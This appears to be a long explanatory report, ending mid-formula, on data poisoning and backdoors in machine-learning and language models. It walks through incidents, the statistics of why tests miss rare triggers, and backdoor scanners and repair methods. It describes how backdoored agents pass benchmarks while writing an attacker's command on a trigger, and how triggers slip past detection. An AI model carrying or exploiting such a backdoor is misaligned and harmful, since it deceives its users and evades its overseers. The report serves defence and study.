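Attackers have tried to poison smaller systems that learn from their users. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. These reports serve as training labels, so this was data poisoning in the strict sense.

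Claims about chatbots are harder to interpret because many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can change the answer without affecting the weights. Correcting the page soon fixes such an answer, but a falsehood learned in training can last until the developer changes the model. Asking the same question with web search turned off helps distinguish the two cases.

One well-known dispute is over whether the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, has manipulated chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. Some chatbots cited the network's pages as sources, which suggests that they retrieved the claims while answering. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found disinformation in only about 5% of the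 answers they collected from four chatbots. They attributed it to a lack of better sources on those subjects, not to successful manipulation. Neither study shows that the network changed a model through its training data.

In a simpler test in 2026, a security engineer spent $12 and made one Wikipedia edit to support an invented claim connected with the card game 6 Nimmt!, and several chatbots then repeated the claim, according to aiflow (2026), which summarises a story in *The Register*. This test also appears to have worked through retrieved text, but an edit that is still there when Wikipedia takes its next snapshot can end up in training data as well.

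An attacker can also tamper with the software around a model. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reported on 30 October 2026 that someone had put malicious code into an official release of the Claude Code extension, which connects Anthropic's coding agent to a code editor. The release was on the marketplace of the editor Cursor, and the malicious code was meant to give an outsider lasting remote access to the user's computer. Cursor removed the release.

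| Case | What the attacker changed or tried to change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Training labels | Strong for the attempts, since Google observed them |
| Pravda network | Retrieved text; any effect on training is unproven | Good that chatbots repeat the claims, disputed as to how often and why |
| 6 Nimmt! claim, 2026 | Probably retrieved text only | Weak: a second-hand account of one person's test |
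| Claude Code extension, 2026 | Software around the model | Fairly strong: a technical analysis, and Cursor withdrew the release |

Of these cases, the extension case is the closest to the coding-agent attacks in the research, because it also aimed to control a developer's machine. The attacker gained that control through an ordinary software attack. As long as such attacks work, criminals have less reason to poison a model, although an altered model could be harder to find and remove.

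### What developers have to do

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names most of the attacks in this field. Where appropriate, systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (which the Act defines as tampering with pretrained components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

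Systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy count as high-risk, so the bank's loan model would fall under Article 15. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The words "where appropriate" leave much to judgement, and the article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

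Official guidance on data is more specific. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners, advises organisations to record where their data came from, keep a signed log of every change and check hashes. It also discusses both weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues found. Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy likewise recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that users verify them.

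A record of the data's origin, or provenance, helps an investigator trace bad data to its supplier and find every model trained on it. Like a model file's hash, it can't show that the contents were clean to begin with.

Semgrep therefore wants independent auditors to examine a developer's data, filtering and training, as outside experts already do for ordinary software. Semgrep has a commercial interest in security checks, but flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, which criticizes its article, also supports independent verification. It objects to Semgrep's emphasis on how hard it is to reverse-engineer a model, and argues that it's better to prove how the model was made, through a verified history, training that others can repeat and files that reveal tampering. Repeating the training would expose a developer who secretly edited the weights afterwards, but it wouldn't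 expose poisoned data, because an auditor who trains on the same records will probably get the same backdoor.

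## Why does a good average score say so little about these failures?

A bank that can't trace every record used to train a model can still test the finished model on past cases. A good average score gives the bank good reason to expect good results on similar cases. But targeted attacks cause errors on inputs that the test leaves out, or on so few of the test inputs that the average barely changes.

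### What a test set estimates

The bank's accuracy figure of 92% comes from 10,000 past loans that it kept out of training. Let $P$ be the source of those loans, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if the model is wrong about application $x$ and 0 if it is right. The test estimates the average error on applications from $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[e(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i)$$

With 10,000 loans, the typical sampling error of this estimate is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points, so the true accuracy on applications from the same source is probably between 91.5% and 92.5%.

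NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy for language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. But even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and an attacker can use others.

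### How an attacker gets around the test

In evasion and backdoor attacks, the attacker chooses the input. An error on one form in ten million has no visible effect on a test score, but an attacker who knows the form can send it every time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a test without failures on inputs from one source sets no upper limit on the failure rate for inputs from another. All the failures could occur on inputs that the first source almost never produces and the second produces nearly every time.

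In targeted poisoning, the attacker shaped the training data around Dana's form, so we can't use the model's average error on forms like hers to estimate its error on hers, even though her form could easily have been in the test set. Xu and colleagues write that such attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level".

Hu and colleagues trained backdoored agents that scored about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests. After pretraining, their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. The clean figures come from a single training run, so such small differences mean little. A customer comparing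 these scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned models, although the natural trigger made them write the attacker's command in about half of single tries.

### The rule of three

Suppose the bank tests its payment agent on 100,000 requests and the agent never pays a stranger. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives:

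$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100,000 tests, the limit is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. If the true rate were higher, the bank would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can rule out only a risk above about 5%.

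The limit applies to requests like those in the test. If one request in ten million carries a trigger, a test of 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of containing even one. For a 95% chance, the bank would need to test about 30 million requests. The table gives the chance that a test misses a failure altogether. The first four rows are Kaur's figures, and the last applies the same formula to the trigger, assuming the trigger always works. AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

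| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.0% |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses these figures both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a failure that happens 1% of the time, but a clean result on a test that size is nearly worthless for much rarer failures.

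The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur gives a standard correction. If each template yields 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the test is about as informative as one with independent prompts that is 3.4 times smaller. The bank's 100,000 requests would then count as about 29,000, and the limit would rise from 0.003% to roughly 0.01%.

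An evaluator who cares about a particular group or prompt has to apply the rule to that part of the test alone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, makes this point about patients of different ages and sexes. If only 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 test requests come from self-employed customers, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 0.3% for them, a limit a hundred times higher than the overall one. Single prompts are often tested only a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers from each model for each prompt and found no failure in 81.7% of the model-prompt combinations. Three clean answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, since a model that fails that often would still give three clean answers about 5% of the time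 (0.37³).

An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. If a payment to a stranger costs $10 million and the bank uses the upper limit of 0.003% as its probability, the expected loss is $300 per request. After a test of only 1,000 requests with no failures, the same calculation would give $30,000, although the agent hasn't changed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution may backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known about the risk.

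### One request and most of the loss

A bank that cares about money more than accuracy can add up the expected loss from ordinary and attacked requests. As before, $h$ is the share of attacked requests, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates on ordinary and attacked ones. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the average costs of a failure in each group, the expected loss per request is:

$$L = (1-h)\,p_0\,c_0 + h\,p_1\,c_1$$

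Suppose the agent handles ten million requests a year, one of which carries a trigger. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary requests | Request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 9,999,999 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 90% |
| Cost of a failure | $100 | $10 million |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $9 million |

One request in ten million causes 90% of the expected loss. In a test of 100,000 requests, the bank would find about 100 ordinary errors, report 99.9% accuracy, and almost certainly miss the trigger. If its engineers then halved the ordinary errors, accuracy would rise to 99.95%, but the expected loss would fall by only 5%.

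### When ordinary errors matter more

If the bank can recall the money the next day and loses only $10,000, the expected loss from the attack falls to $9,000 a year, less than 1% of the cost of ordinary errors. The expected loss from the attack equals the cost of ordinary errors when a successful attack costs about $1.1 million. Attackers may also be rarer than the table assumes. If the trigger appears once in a hundred years, the expected loss from a $10 million attack is $90,000 a year, and the bank should worry more about its 10,000 ordinary errors.

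The test set contains no information about $h$, so the bank has to estimate it from fraud records and from what an attacker could gain. No one has confirmed a case of targeted pretraining poisoning in a major model, which is a reason to keep the estimate for that kind of attack low. But $h$ can rise quickly, because someone who makes $10 million from one request has a strong incentive to send another.

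Defences can also cost more than the attacks they prevent. Suppose a defence stops the bank's attacker completely but causes the agent to get one more ordinary request in a hundred wrong. That adds 100,000 errors a year. At $100 each, they cost $10 million, which is more than the $9 million expected loss that the defence prevents.

A loss of one percentage point is small for adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the set of pictures and the type of attack. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every design exactly, the average loss was 8.5 points, and the defended models still classified only 46.7% of attacked pictures correctly. Bunzel suggests that a loss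 of two points may be an acceptable "insurance premium", while ten points may make a model unusable. These figures come from pictures and may not apply to payments. Adversarial training also addresses only small changes to the input, so the bank would be giving up accuracy to protect against a different attack from the one in the table.

Kaur weighs consequences in the same way to decide how large a test should be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model seems equally likely to be either. To justify release, a test with no failures must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 independent test cases. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. A bank whose mistakes are cheap to correct can accept much weaker evidence.

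### Measuring the worst group

One alternative to the overall average is to measure accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared against water. It classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

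They then trained models to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. This alone did little for two of the three tasks, because a large network can fit every training example, including those in the worst group, and still do badly on new ones. The method worked once they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, using a strong penalty on large weights for pictures and a shorter training run for text.

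| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point while worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 46 points, a much better trade-off than adversarial training offers. The method in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reached 71.5% accuracy on average and 61.3% in the worst group on Adult, a set of census records that is closer to a loan form. Across the paper's experiments, ordinary training did moderately well on average but had worst-group accuracies close to zero.

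Worst-group accuracy remains useful when the mix of groups changes, because a model's accuracy on any mix is at least as high as its accuracy on the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this property for patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered, a pattern that may shift as clinical practice changes. The same property gives some protection against an attacker who can choose which group applicants come from but not which applicants within that group.

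An attacker who can pick the individual applicant can do far more damage. The bank can measure results only for groups it has already defined. If it compares applicants by age, town and occupation, it won't look separately at people who asked for an amount ending in 37 dollars. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes inputs with a trigger as an "adversarially constructed subpopulation". Only the attacker knows how to find its members, and the bank's records may not contain any.

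Protecting every possible group isn't a solution either. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too wide a range of inputs can produce an overly pessimistic model that guards against implausible cases. At the extreme, each applicant is a group of one, and the bank has no other examples to estimate that group's error from.

### Measuring the worst cases and the costliest errors

Tail measures don't require anyone to define groups. One of them, conditional value at risk, comes from finance and is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used it to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the 11, scored the harm in each answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), but a higher average over the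 worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499).

But the average and the tail ranked the other nine models identically, so a buyer choosing from this list would have learned little more from the tail. The tail was also too wide to isolate a failure that happens once in ten million requests, since the worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts. A narrower tail takes many more runs to measure. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) reduces the number of runs by concentrating on the steps of a task that most affect the tail estimate. Rare-event estimators, such as the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), can estimate lower failure rates, but only for an input that the evaluator already has.

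Cost-weighted measures count some mistakes more heavily than others, and they can matter even without an attacker. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, counting a missed malignant lesion as ten times as bad as a false alarm. One model trained without this weighting was 83.1% accurate but recognised only 0.8% of the malignant lesions. Their cost-weighted model was 83.2% accurate and recognised 41.3%. Most lesions in the data were benign, so a model could achieve high accuracy by labelling nearly every lesion benign.

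In this case, the weighting did not lower accuracy, while simpler ways of weighting the same errors lowered it by about one or two percentage points. Even the best model missed more than half of the malignant lesions, and about half of its warnings were false. For the bank, a cost-weighted test would count a wrongly approved ten-million-dollar loan far more heavily than a wrongly refused small one, but it would catch the failure only if the test data included an example of it.

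An evaluator can search for a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up. Kaur gives an invented example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed search then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. But if the search also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failed search would cut the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a search informative, and the evaluator also has to try the search on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

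### What a second check adds

The bank can also reduce the damage without finding the trigger, by checking what the agent is about to do. Having a person review all ten million requests at $1 each would cost $10 million, more than the $9 million expected loss from the attack. But suppose only 2,000 payments a year exceed $1 million. Reviewing each of those carefully at $50 would cost $100,000, and if reviewers stopped 80% of the fraudulent ones, the expected loss would fall to $1.8 million. An attacker could respond by keeping payments below $1 million, but would then have to get many of them through to steal as much.

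A bank can easily see how large a payment is, but a loan decision that an attacker has flipped may look like any other. The vulnerability scores from Xu and colleagues could help the bank choose which decisions to review for targeted poisoning. The scores don't cover backdoors, because how hard a backdoor is to plant depends mostly on its trigger.

An automatic second check costs less per request, but it helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose the agent obeys the trigger 90% of the time. If a second check misses 10% of the resulting payments, the attack succeeds 9% of the time and the expected loss falls to $0.9 million. If the second check is another model trained on the same poisoned data, it might miss 90% of them, and the expected loss would still be $8.1 million. In either case, the two models could agree on almost every ordinary request, so the bank couldn't tell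 from their agreement in testing which kind of check it had.

A useful second check relies on different information from the first. The bank could phone the customer on a number it already has, or compare an applicant's stated income with a tax record. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary provides much less protection, because the agent may have left out the detail that would have made the reviewer stop the payment.

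## Can a tampered model be recognised and repaired?

A second check limits the damage from a tampered model but leaves the tampering in place. A bank could attempt four tasks to deal with the tampering itself.

| Task | What the bank examines | What it can then do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned data | Training records | Delete the bad records and train again | People who download a model rarely have its training data |
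| Flag a suspicious input | Each request as it arrives | Refuse the request or pass it to an employee | The backdoor stays in the model |
| Recognise a backdoored model | The weights and the model's answers | Reject the model | The bank still needs a model |
| Remove the behaviour | The weights, which it changes | Keep using the model | Without the trigger, nobody can test whether the repair worked |

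Being able to recognise tampering doesn't guarantee being able to repair it. Antoun and colleagues could use certain features to spot a trigger, but switching those features off rarely stopped the backdoor. A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without ever learning whether there was one.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to recognise backdoored language models. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it works in four steps.

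The first step makes the model leak its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model then generates a user request, often a near copy of a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 word-selection settings to get a variety of texts.

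The second step is to search the leaked text for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The trigger is in every poisoned example, so it should be among these strings.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signals. One is attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger received almost no weight when the model processed the question after it, which suggests that the model handles the two separately. Another signal is entropy, a measure of how random the model's next token is:

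$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. The last signal is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

The fourth step tests the ten best candidates on 24 other questions. The scanner flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For models that write code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known security flaws.

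### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that had learned to answer any request containing the trigger with a fixed hostile phrase. It recognised 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also recognised five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The researchers had trained all but two of the 47 backdoored models themselves.

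Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

In the five missed models with the fixed phrase, the candidates barely changed the answers. Either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the third ranked it below the top ten. Two earlier scanners mostly did worse on the same models. One, BAIT, found 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in the three families where it finished within a day, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner.

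Many backdoors also respond to imperfect copies of their trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. For one of the code models, the scanner found a string that worked but didn't resemble the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor. A defender can therefore show that a model is unsafe without recovering the exact trigger.

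Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a closed model that customers reach only over the internet, that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that nobody has tried it on models that also process images. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The study also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to backdoors planted by a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining set.

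The whole method depends on the first step, and models don't always leak their poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai checked this on their own backdoored model and found that only one of 512 samples was related to the hidden behaviour. They tested one model for leakage and didn't run the complete scanner, so the result is weak evidence of how often the scanner would fail.

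### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models differ.

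One of their test models had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts written without knowledge of the backdoors, and the Harry Potter group showed the largest difference. Its prompts did not need to contain the exact trigger for the difference to appear. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have learned from this comparison which subject to investigate.

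The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the string has no related subjects that might lead an auditor to it. The researchers also manually added a few groups close to the triggers, which probably made some backdoors easier to find. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

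Two studies from June 2026 found that removing a backdoor with a known trigger can also remove one with an unknown trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant their own backdoor in a model, then train the model to answer properly when the planted backdoor's trigger appears.

This can work because backdoors with the same purpose have similar effects inside a model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity and compared the directions of these changes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Even some pairs of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a writing style, had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

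In the main tests, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table shows the results when the defender received a model that already had the backdoor. An AI judge rated helpfulness from 0 to 10.

| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inserted string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
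| Llama-3.1-8B | Writing style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inserted string | 84.8% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.7% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Inserted string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Writing style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
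| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.5% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

Each success rate comes from 99 requests in a single run, so 1.0% is one request. Training on refusals alone, without a planted backdoor, left the three Llama backdoors working on 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% of requests, so much of the repair's effect comes from the planted backdoor. The whole repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about a tenth in all three tests, though Iwahana and colleagues see no substantial loss of usefulness.

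The defender can attempt the repair without knowing the trigger, but needs to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the defender's planted backdoor made the model insult users and the attacker's unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, the repair reduced the attack's success rate from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen. On Mistral, the rate rose slightly, from 82.8% to 83.8%. A bank worried about payments to strangers could plant a backdoor for that behaviour, but the repair might miss an attacker's backdoor that leaks customer records.

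The other study, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each was meant to have eight backdoors, but some didn't learn all of them. Two backdoors changed the output's language, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other triggers.

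In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either capital-letter backdoor also suppressed the French one, which had worked almost every time before. Training on clean text for the same length of time left the backdoors intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors, however, still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

Removing one backdoor tended to remove another when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the other directly. Across the Llama model's checkpoints, the rank correlation between the difference in these changes and the other backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Similar purposes are therefore only a rough guide to which backdoors will disappear together, since changing the language and changing the capital letters have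 little in common on the surface.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors and later remove them as a kind of vaccination. The closest test used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted two language backdoors during pretraining. The researchers then added others, and removing one of these, which forced lower-case text, weakened the language backdoors. But nearly all the triggers in the study were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

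The removals had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the larger Qwen3 model scored 70.0% with the backdoors and 69.5% to 69.8% after each removal. It had scored 74.7% before the backdoors were planted. Bouger and colleagues attribute this earlier loss to the extra training on web text, not to the backdoors themselves. A defender who planted a backdoor in the same way would still have this loss, though the larger Llama model lost only 0.9 points at that stage.

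Researchers could measure how well these repairs worked because they had planted the "unknown" backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. A bank that repairs a downloaded model can check that its own planted trigger no longer works, but it can't test for an attacker's unknown trigger in the same way.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether better scanners could eventually solve the problem. Its main example is also a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan model. The contractor can then sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their forms and guarantees approval.

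Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a model with a backdoor, and $D$ any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$. An efficient test that flags 5% of honestly trained models would therefore also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

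The first construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can verify the signature but nobody else can forge one. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input by querying the model would have forged a signature. This proof covers only testers who submit inputs, and someone who reads the weights may be able to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show that signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

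The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple training method that first draws random numbers to define the model's features. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph. A fast solution to one of these problems would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

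These theorems rule out a universal test that is efficient and works against every dishonest contractor. They don't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on. The stronger proof covers two simple types of model, not the deep networks behind chatbots. It also assumes the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

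The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor used them correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof helps only if the bank can specify the whole training procedure in advance.

### Can poisoned data hide a secret rule?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a more hopeful result for defenders when attackers can act only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

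Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule based on a secret key. With the easier kind, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, while both stayed at chance with the harder kind.

The bank would have trouble getting the examples. With a stack of fraudulent applications, investigators might discover that every amount ended in 37, but before the first fraud they would have nothing to learn from. The theorem is about reconstructing a rule from labelled examples, so it doesn't provide a way to detect or remove a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

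### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that no test can find, which it compares to washing hands without first checking for germs. The method works out the answer for a given input from the model's answers to random inputs, which a backdoor rarely affects, instead of relying on the model's direct answer.

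Suppose the right credit limit is always a tenth of an applicant's income. Dana earns $100,000, so her limit should be $10,000, but a tampered model gives her $50,000. The bank instead runs the model on two random incomes and gets limits of $4,000 for an income of $40,000 and $6,000 for $60,000. A straight line through these points gives $10,000 at Dana's income. If the model is wrong about 1% of incomes, at least 98% of such pairs contain no wrong limit, so the bank can repeat the calculation with several pairs and take the median.

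With many features, the two random forms have to lie on a straight line with Dana's, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that they can be chosen so that each is still a typical random form. The weakness is that extending the line magnifies small errors. Their basic theorem guarantees a result within $\delta$ of the proper value only if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of features. For a form with 20 features and a tolerance of $1,000, the model would usually have to be accurate to within $2.50.

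The guarantee holds for any input the attacker chooses, however the attacker tampered with the model, but only if the true answers follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. The linear version also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range, which real loan applications aren't. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to chatbot questions have this kind of structure, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might work on real models.

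### When can a defender flag the trigger?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how to flag a suspicious input, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with an honest function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and then changes the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender sees either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

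With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is:

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

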